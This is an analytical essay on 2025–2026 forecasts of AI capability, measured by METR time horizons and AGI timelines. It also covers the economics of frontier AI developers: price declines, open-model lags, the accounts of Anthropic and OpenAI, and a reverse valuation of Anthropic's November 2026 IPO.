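Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also became more cautious that August but did not predict a plateau. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In a later comment at Redwood Research, Greenblatt said the revision was mostly a response to the whole year's progress, and GPT-5's launch was just an occasion to write it up.

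Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. That gives about 15.5 hours by late November 2026 if we start from METR's first figure for GPT-5, or about 24 hours if we start from its later, higher figure. METR now puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, so the forecast was either a little low or nearly right. However, METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, which makes 170 look much too slow. METR has since changed its tasks, so the error can't be measured exactly. The forecast for 2029 can't be scored yet, but Greenblatt thought that meeting it would probably take doublings of about 96 days, and METR's estimate is much closer to that than to 170.

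Ajeya Cotra's forecast had the same problem. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, by then at METR, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

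METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the one that replaced it. This shows how easily forecasters can overcorrect just after forecasting too low. It doesn't prove that the abandoned forecast was better, because the November tasks are new and harder, and Cotra had doubted that METR could write tasks long enough to measure the best models.

### Where forecasters stand now

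Several of the best-known forecasts now fall within a few years of each other, although they describe different events. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). His co-founder, Shane Legg, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

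| Forecaster | Event | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind researcher | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
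| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

The LEAP panel includes experts and superforecasters, and Todd found that both groups underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. The panel also answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. Both facts are reasons to give less weight to the date it predicts, though its definition is stricter than most.

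In June 2025 Patel was still a doubter, arguing that it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models and that this, more than stodgy management, explained why large companies weren't using them to transform their work (Patel, 2025). Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

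The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI systems prove theorems but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where developers mainly want to know whether a method works. Much of the work is trying combinations of known ideas, which models do tirelessly. This describes a lot of AI research reasonably well, but testing an idea can take a month on thousands of chips, which costs far more than checking a proof.

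Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates suggest. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil traces the disagreement to whether AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep speeding up their own progress for long. Erdil sees too little evidence that they could. Erdil expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does, but not a plateau. Erdil's forecast for 2027 still includes AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

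### Capability and economic effect

Some people who sound sceptical about AI expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this but think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, if AI made drug discovery much faster, companies would still need to run clinical trials, which take years, so patients would see little benefit until testing also became faster.

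This argument held up better after GPT-5's launch than Newport's did because it never depended on a plateau. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers won over by disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. Rebutting it would take evidence about how quickly companies change, which another benchmark record won't provide.

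Kapoor and colleagues also claim that models' performance on open-ended work is falling further behind their performance on work that a computer can check. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Wiblin agrees that models are much worse at messy tasks but thinks nobody has a good enough measure to tell whether the gap is growing. Either an inability to do messy work or companies' slowness to reorganise would keep AI's effect on the economy small for now, so flat economic statistics can't show which is the cause. Better models could fix the first problem but may not help much with the second.

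Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but most of his social ones were not. Todd's record seems to show the opposite, since forecasts of capability failed while forecasts of little effect on GDP held. But predicting that a large economy won't change much in 18 months is easy. AI companies can also grow enormously without noticeably affecting GDP. Revenue of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an investor could be right about GDP and still be badly wrong about Anthropic.

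### Turning disagreement into probabilities

An investor can weigh forecasters by the probability each gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster expected fast progress and gave last year's result a 40% chance, while another expected a slowdown and gave it 10%. An investor who had trusted them equally should now give the first four times the weight of the second, or 80% and 20%. If the first now sees a 90% chance that the trend will last another year and the second sees 60%, the weighted estimate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

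Repeating that step for every question in Todd's table would be a mistake because the results aren't independent. If they were, five results like this one would give the first forecaster 4⁵, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many forecasts fell between that trend and the slower one before it. When the faster trend continued, forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons were all wrong for the same reason, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to five.

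The same caution applies to the forecasters. Todd, Wiblin and Patel all use METR's work, and Patel wrote the November essay with help from Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. If a METR result is twice as likely when fast progress will continue as when progress is about to slow, it should move a reader from even odds to a 67% chance that fast progress will continue. A reader who counts the result once for each of five commentators who mention it will end up at 97%. It helps to ask what each person knows that the others don't. Legg and Hassabis can see unreleased models, which is an advantage, but they also lead a company that benefits from high expectations. Erdil works for the same company and is much less confident about the next few years, so people with inside knowledge evidently still disagree.

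Skill at forecasting in other fields may not help much in forecasting AI. Superforecasters had excellent records in geopolitics but did worse than AI experts at forecasting AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question.

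Raising the next forecast because recent ones were too low would make it worse if the forecaster has already corrected for the error. Todd, for example, had corrected both of the main mistakes by the end of 2025, and now suspects that a later forecast, of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, was too high.

Cautious forecasts will also be too low in every year of a boom except the last, when people who follow the trend make the largest mistakes. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate that would have multiplied it by 85 in a year. Growth at that pace would have raised its run rate from $47 billion in May to about $143 billion by August. The actual run rate for the third quarter was about $67 billion. Forecasters had underestimated Anthropic for a year, but anyone who responded by extending its growth curve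 would have predicted more than twice the actual run rate three months ahead.

### The chance that the trend breaks

To value an AI company, an investor needs to estimate the chance that fast progress will last several years. The first step is to define a break in that progress, for example as a full year in which time horizons take more than seven months to double, about twice METR's latest estimate of the doubling time. The definition may need to change as horizons lengthen. Planned Obsolescence points out that very long projects usually divide into shorter tasks, so a horizon of a year might not mean much. The definition could instead use a score on Epoch's index or a success rate on real jobs.

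If a trend has a chance p of breaking each year, the chance that it lasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 15% a year, the chance that it lasts five years is 0.85⁵, or about 44%.

| Yearly chance of a break | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

Someone can therefore be right to expect the trend to continue for the next two years and still be wrong to assume it will last five.

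There is no reliable way to measure p, but Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting point. If something has lasted n years without a break, and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts the chance of a break in the next year at 1 ÷ (n + 2). METR's exponential trend goes back about seven years, which gives 11%. The faster trend is about three years old, which gives 20%. A p of 15% is a compromise between them. Another two years of fast progress would lower the second estimate from 20% to 14%, which is a useful change but would still leave the trend far from certain to continue.

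Disagreement about p, the yearly chance that improvement stops, also affects the answer. Suppose an investor thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The chance that improvement lasts five years is then the average of 77% and 24%, or about 51%. Using the average p of 15% gives only 44%. Averaging the yearly chances first understates the chance of a long run, so it is better to calculate that chance separately for each forecaster and then average the results.

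The risk may also change over time. Wiblin expects a chip shortage to slow the growth of training compute by about 2030. If the chance of a break is 10% in each of the next three years and 25% in each of the two after that, the trend has a 41% chance of lasting five years, close to the original estimate. But its chance of lasting three years rises from 61% to 73%.

A break in the trend could mean slower growth rather than a plateau. If doubling times went back to seven months or a little more, horizons would still grow about threefold a year. Progress could also speed up, which an investor might also count as a break. Someone who starts with the 44% estimate might divide the other 56% into 32% for slower growth, 14% for a plateau and 10% for an acceleration. These shares are only illustrative, but writing them down makes an investor decide how likely a plateau is and gives each capability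 path a probability to use in a valuation.

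## When better models bring profit and when they do not

An investor who can forecast what models will be able to do still has to work out who will profit from it. Suppose an AI agent does a job that would have cost a law firm $100 in staff time, and the firm pays the developer $20. The firm saves $80. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on*, reports that Anthropic had an implied gross margin of 85% and an adjusted operating margin of 15%. At those margins, $3 of the $20 would pay for serving the customer, and $14 would pay for training, research, staff and other costs. The developer would keep the remaining $3, or 3% of what the firm would have spent on staff time.

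That 3% is the developer's profit capture, the share of the value from better models that a company keeps as profit. The developer's suppliers take in more from the same job. Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so $11.60 of the $20 would go to cloud providers and chip makers, who must cover their own costs from it.

### The links between capability and profit

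A developer's yearly profit is roughly

Profit = N × (P − c) − F

N is the number of jobs customers buy, P is the average price of a job, and c is the cost of running the model to do one job. F is the developer's spending that doesn't depend on how many jobs it sells, including research and training the next model. Capability affects profit only by changing these four numbers, and it can change some of them for the worse.

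A better model raises N only if it is better at work people want to buy. One early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 praised its ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" other aspects and did not recommend it over Claude Opus 5.5 for coding (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Customers also have to change how they work. A law firm may take months to decide which jobs to hand over and who will check them, and until then a better model earns nothing extra from that firm.

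The price depends on what rivals can do. If a second developer's model can do the law firm's job equally well, the two developers may undercut each other until the price is not far above the $3 it costs them to do the job. The job is still worth $100 to the firm, which now keeps nearly all of that value.

More capable models can also cost more to run. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often take more steps, and the developer pays for those steps every time a task is run. Suppose a short job sells for $1 and costs 15 cents to run, and a job ten times as long costs $1.50 to run. If customers will pay only $5 for the long job, the gross margin falls from 85% to 70%. The developer still makes more money per job, but it needs more chips for each dollar of sales.

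The next model may cost more than the current one brings in. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, revenue must also quadruple each year to keep compute from taking a larger share of it.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year, which is the best-known evidence that customers benefit from progress more than developers do. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured this fall on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, using the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

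The price of using an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the decline at 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years. If the early rate lasted six months, a job that cost $100 when a model first managed it would cost about $12 by the end. They suggest that developers may be able to charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition and better technology bring the price down. A developer that depends on that premium has only a few months to earn back much of its training cost.

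Developers' own price lists look much less alarming. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimates that, for models of constant capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 59%. Developers barely changed the prices of models already on sale. They released better models at similar prices, and the average list price rose by about 7% a year. Zhu finds no such fall between January and July 2026.

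Both results can be right. Roodman follows the cheapest model that can pass a given test, while Zhu covers cheap and expensive models together. Zhu's token counts include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so they can't be used to test Epoch's result. They also don't show that the price of a completed task has fallen. List prices also leave out private discounts, which may have grown.

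If a developer kept selling the same model, it would have to compete with ever cheaper ways of doing the same work. It could instead keep replacing its models and charge about as much per token as before, but it would have to pay for the replacements.

The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues more optimistically in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to frontier developers than they appear, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance. This is a good reason to think that frontier developers can match low prices, but they may still earn little at those prices. If everyone's cost per job falls from $3 to 30 cents, competition can bring the price down just as far. A developer then gains only if customers buy many more jobs or its own costs fall faster than its rivals'.

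### How far behind the open models are

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so its price tends towards the cost of running it. A frontier developer therefore needs to know how soon such a model will match its own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index and finds the day when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

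These lags depend on when they are measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open model arrives. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. Developers may also have had equally good models in private for some time, though an unreleased model brings in no sales.

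*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the closed model that began the era. This halving is a weak basis for a forecast, because three eras give only two comparisons and the team chose its benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity". The paper's observation that the gap moves in cycles is more useful. A frontier developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done. Cloutier and colleagues therefore think the trend is less bad for frontier developers than it first looks.

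The same lag gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. If time horizons double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates for closed models, the closed model can do tasks 1.7 times as long as the open model can. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be 2.3. If doubling slowed to seven months, it would be 1.5. If progress stopped, the advantage would disappear once open models caught up. A slowdown can therefore hurt a leader even if its rivals work no faster.

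### Whether customers pay for the best model

So far, companies with frontier models have earned most of the revenue. Stewart cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu that six leading Chinese AI companies, many of which release open weights, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and Moonshot's was $1 billion.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much people use open models, though. When a company runs Moonshot's model on its own computers or rents it from another host, Moonshot may receive little or nothing. Cloutier and colleagues note that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Ho and Wu's numbers are also consistent with a market in which people use open models heavily and pay little for them. Such a market would benefit users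 but make it harder for any company to charge a premium for the same work.

Customers have reason to pay more for a model that fails less often when failure is expensive. Suppose a job costs $150 when an employee does it. A frontier model charges $10 and succeeds 60% of the time, and an open model charges $3 and succeeds 50% of the time. If the employee redoes every failure, the average cost is $70 with the frontier model and $78 with the open one, so the frontier model is worth buying even at more than three times the price. If the job is routine and both models succeed 98% of the time, the average costs are $13 and $6, so the open model is a much better buy.

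This fits Mozilla's finding that either kind of model can handle tasks of under eight hours, and that open models close behind the leader sell for 30% to 60% of its price. It also fits reports that some business customers moved to cheaper models while others kept increasing their spending on Claude. As open models improve, more jobs become routine in this sense, so the frontier developer has to keep finding harder jobs where its lead makes a difference.

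Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson told Shao that being first can justify the expense of developing a frontier model. Revenue growth often depends on reaching a threshold before anyone else, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude Code. A frontier model can also help its developer make its other models cheaper to train and run. But the advantage has to last long enough for the developer to recover the expense.

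### What a lead is worth

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train. It earns $1 billion a month in gross profit while it is ahead and $0.2 billion a month once a rival has matched it. The developer replaces it after a year.

| Length of lead | Gross profit over twelve months | Left after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $8.8bn | $3.8bn |
| 4 months | $5.6bn | $0.6bn |
| 2 months | $4.0bn | −$1.0bn |

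With a lead of L months, the developer's gross profit is L + 0.2 × (12 − L) billion dollars, so it breaks even at 3.25 months. Shortening the lead from four months to two reduces gross profit by less than a third but turns a small profit into a loss. Neither the model's capability nor its replacement's changes from row to row.

As training costs rise, a developer has to stay ahead of its competitors for longer to recover them. If the next model costs $25 billion and earns three times as much a month as this one, the developer loses $8.2 billion with a four-month lead and needs a lead of almost seven and a half months to break even. Better models pay for themselves only if gross profit grows about as fast as the cost of training, or if leads get longer.

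Now suppose progress stops. The developer saves $5 billion a year because there is no better model to train, but its rivals have all the time they need to catch up. The table compares a typical later year in four cases.

| Case | Developer's profit | Chip makers | Users of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues and the leader stays ahead | $7bn | Growing orders for training and running models | Better models at high prices |
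| Progress continues and rivals match each model in two months | −$1bn | Growing orders, while investors cover the losses | Better models at low prices |
| Progress stops and the leader keeps its advantage | $12bn | Fewer orders for training, steady orders for running models | The same models at high prices |
| Progress stops and rivals catch up | $2.4bn, then less | Fewer orders for training, perhaps more for cheap use | The same models, getting cheaper |

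The developer earns more on a plateau whether or not it keeps its advantage, partly because the example leaves out growth. If gross profit and training costs both doubled every year, the $7 billion in the top row would become $14 billion a year later and exceed the $12 billion. The plateau figures also assume that the developer can stop spending, but a developer that has signed long contracts for compute may not be able to.

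The $12 billion is the least likely figure in the table. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that an advantage based on a fixed level of capability would be hard to keep. If models stopped improving, a leader would need something its rivals couldn't copy by training a model to hold its prices, such as cheaper computers or software that customers had built into their daily work. Without that, even the $2.4 billion would shrink as more sellers offered the same thing.

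Continued progress matters more to chip makers than which developer wins. A race in which every developer loses money can be excellent for chip makers, since each developer has to buy chips for its next model, but the race lasts only as long as someone pays for the losses. Users do best when models keep improving and several companies compete to sell them, which is the worst case for developers.

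### Anthropic's accounts

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November. Its figures, together with Shao's and the first-half compute bill, allow a rough comparison of the first three quarters of the year.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
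| First quarter | $4.7bn | about 71% | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 48% | $1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

Up to June, Anthropic's accounts seemed to fit the case in which progress continues and the leader stays ahead. Damodaran (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* that compute costs had fallen from over 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. Sales had grown so much that the company could spend heavily on new models and still make an operating profit.

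That improvement reversed in the third quarter. Revenue rose by 47%, while the compute bill rose by 77% to $9.9 billion. About 80 cents of every extra dollar of revenue went on extra compute. Anthropic usually orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and when customers or researchers need more than it has ordered, it pays higher prices for short-term capacity. It spent about $5 billion on short-term capacity in the quarter.

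Anthropic blames the loss mainly on those short-term compute purchases and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The explanation is plausible. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute (Anthropic says only "significantly more"), the premium came to about $1.7 billion. Without that premium, the company would have made an operating profit, and compute would have been about 49% of revenue, nearly the same as in the second quarter. On this reading, the problem was too much demand. But compute would still have stopped falling as a share of revenue, and Anthropic would have had to forecast its needs more than a year ahead to avoid the premium.

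The adjusted operating margin of 15%, slightly better than the 11% in earlier press reports, gives a profit of about $2.5 billion, but the official result is a loss of $567 million. The donation charge explains only part of this difference, so the adjusted figure must leave out other costs too.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, far more than any of these sums. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure, including $121 billion for Google's cloud. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rijo describes the payments as stretching over two decades. They would then average $45 billion a year, not much more than the $40 billion a year that Anthropic already spends on compute. If most of the payments fall in the first ten years, the average for those years could approach $90 billion, which is more than the company's current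 annual revenue.

These commitments make it less likely that a plateau would save Anthropic money. The company could stop training new models, but it would still owe for the computers. It would have to use them to serve paying customers or rent them to someone else, while other developers might be trying to do the same.

More than 1,900 of its customers have each spent over $1 million in the past year, and about 250 of those have spent over $10 million, but the top five provide a quarter of revenue. Losing an average-sized customer among those five would cut revenue by 5%. At an 85% gross margin, and with other costs unchanged, that would eliminate more than a quarter of the adjusted operating profit. Customers that large also have strong reason to test cheaper models or demand a discount.

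### OpenAI's slower growth

OpenAI's year shows that a better model can quickly win a developer customers, but that the effect can also fade quickly. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits competitive new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also cites stronger demand for the newer models. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter.

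Then OpenAI's run-rate revenue stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, a fifth below the company's own expectations. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Google's new Neon model was also gaining users, and business customers had plenty of alternatives. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that existing customers had not raised their spending. The figures cover only two months and come from anonymous sources, but they are what one would expect if buyers can change models easily.

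The company also loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109% (凤凰网, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). Revenue was growing faster than losses, so OpenAI was getting closer to profitability until revenue stalled. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Journal's view that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". Landymore gives a larger quarterly loss of $13.5 billion. The $10.9 billion figure matches the adjusted margin, so the larger one may include costs that the adjustment removes.

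When a cloud provider sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the full amount as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of its partnerships. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $80 under that method, though each would receive $80. Part of Anthropic's lead in revenue therefore comes from this difference in accounting, but a gap of $7 billion in a quarter is probably too large for accounting alone to explain.

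### The critics and the companies

The writer Ed Zitron thinks hardly any of this spending makes sense. In *The AI Industry Is Losing* (June 2026), he argued that the data centres had only two important customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both depended on outside funding. By his count, the two companies account for about $748 billion of the work that the big cloud providers have under contract but have not yet delivered, which is half or more of the total. Oracle borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI and depends on OpenAI's promise to spend $300 billion. Zitron quotes a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of finance and a long investment slump.

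Some suppliers have increased their exposure by helping to finance their customers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes cloud providers arranging debt for AI companies, and Nvidia backing debt that OpenAI uses to build data centres full of its chips. If such a customer can't pay, the supplier loses future orders and may also have to cover the loan. On the day news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12%, though Nvidia was also in trouble over its chief executive's Senate testimony.

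Zitron is right that a few companies buy most of the compute, and that matters a great deal to chip makers and cloud providers. The claim that there is no real demand behind those purchases looks much weaker now. Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter that ended just as Zitron's article appeared, and its business generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year. Most of its revenue comes from outside its five biggest customers. Zitron's description still fits OpenAI much better, since OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

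OpenAI replies that it is "still in the very early stages" of earning money from the technology. It told Forlini that its run-rate revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing rapidly, and that cybersecurity products were another major focus. Advertising could make OpenAI less dependent on having the best model, because people may keep using a familiar free chatbot that is good enough. A source familiar with the company's finances put its balance sheet at $130 billion, enough to last almost three years at the current rate of spending.

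Anthropic argues that customers who build Claude into their operations won't want to remove it. Its net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, is about 900%. Customers who stayed have found much more for Claude to do, but the figure doesn't show how many would remain if a rival offered the same quality for half the price. The third quarter was a partial test because OpenAI was cutting prices and winning users, and Anthropic still added $5.4 billion in revenue. But nearly everyone's AI budget was growing then. Damodaran points out that companies may cut their spending on agents when business is bad. Anthropic has yet to go through a recession with customers of this size, and its payments for compute would still fall due during one.

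## What a company's price assumes about its future

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so investors can now compare its accounts with a public price. The closing share price that day is undisputed, but reports of the company's total value differ by almost half a trillion dollars.

### The listing

In August, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected a listing at $2 trillion or more. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* that the figure came from the investors' own models and that senior executives had not settled on a target, even privately. Etzioni (2026) notes in *Etzioni on AI* that by late October the company's bankers were reportedly thinking of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

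On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the company's value at up to $1.02 trillion, well below the $1.5 trillion that investors had recently been discussing, mostly because it counted fewer shares. That figure is $78 times the roughly 13.09 billion shares expected to be outstanding after the sale. It leaves out about 1.8 billion shares that people can buy at fixed prices under options, and another 1.1 billion promised to staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) adds these and gets $1.24 trillion. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, also counts other securities that could become shares and gets as much as $1.4 trillion, which implies a fully diluted count of about 18 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read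 an AI Headline*, found headlines that day with values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, all of which the filing supports.

Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83, above the range. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they fell almost to $83 the next day before closing at $88.91. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that the shares dropped below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Forlini.

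| | Share price | Value of shares outstanding (about 13.2 billion) | Fully diluted value (about 18 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83 | $1.10tn | $1.5tn |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $1.47tn | $2.01tn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28tn | $1.75tn |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.17tn | $1.60tn |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $1.6tn | about $2.2tn |

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and the reports of $1.75 trillion describe the same closing price.

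The larger share count is usually better for working out what a price assumes. If the profits will eventually be divided among 18 billion shares, one share is worth $97.17 only if the whole company is worth $1.75 trillion. This overstates the value a little, because people with options must pay Anthropic for their shares. Valuations in private funding rounds usually use the larger count too, so the $965 billion valuation in May is comparable with the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which is about 55% higher.

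Some of the buyers were also Anthropic's suppliers. Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and others agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. These companies earn money when Anthropic buys compute, so their purchases are weaker evidence that the shares are worth the price than an outsider's would be. Google's purchase brought in $10 billion, but it partly replaced financing that Anthropic could already request. Zinner notes that it cut the amount Anthropic could later request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion.

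### Working backwards from a price

A reverse valuation starts from the price and works out what future revenue would justify it. Suppose investors pay P for a company and want a return of r a year. If it pays no dividends, it has to be worth P(1 + r)^T after T years. Assume that by then it is a mature company with revenue R, that it keeps a share m of that revenue as operating profit after tax, and that a mature company is worth k dollars for each dollar of such profit. Its value is then R × m × k. Setting the two values equal gives

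R = P(1 + r)^T ÷ (m × k)

Damodaran did a calculation of this kind in August for the rumoured price of $2 trillion. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* assumes a discount rate of 10% and an after-tax margin of 30%, and finds that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, or close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. These results imply a k of about 14, though the slides don't state it. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to $5.19 trillion in ten years, and 30% of $1.2 trillion is $360 billion, so k is about 14.4. The fifteen-year result gives 13.9. A k of about 14 is reasonable for a company that grows 3% a year and pays out all its profit, since 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) is 14.3.

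The first-day value of $1.75 trillion is seven eighths of $2 trillion, so justifying it would take seven eighths of the revenue, or about $1.05 trillion a year in ten years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would have to grow more than fifteenfold to reach that level. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change from the base case | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
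|---|---|---|
| None | $1.05tn | 32% |
| Price of $1.28tn (shares outstanding only) | $0.77tn | 27% |
| Price of $2.17tn (4 December) | $1.30tn | 34% |
| Return of 8% | $0.87tn | 29% |
| Return of 12% | $1.26tn | 34% |
| Maturity in 7 years | $0.79tn | 42% |
| Maturity in 15 years | $1.69tn | 24% |
| Margin of 20% | $1.58tn | 37% |
| Margin of 10% | $3.15tn | 47% |
| k of 20 | $0.76tn | 27% |

The margin has the widest range of plausible values, and Anthropic's accounts are little help in choosing one. Even the third quarter's adjusted operating margin of 15% is half the 30% in the base case. The 15% is before tax and, according to Sacra, leaves out the shares the company pays its staff.

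The rows for the rate of return understate its effect, because investors who want a higher return will also pay less for a mature company. At a 12% return and the same 3% growth, k falls to about 11 and the revenue needed rises to $1.63 trillion.

A longer wait raises the revenue the company needs but lowers the annual growth rate needed to reach it. An investor who expects slow progress could therefore still justify the first-day price if revenue grew 24% a year until 2041 and the market became large enough to support a company with $1.69 trillion of sales.

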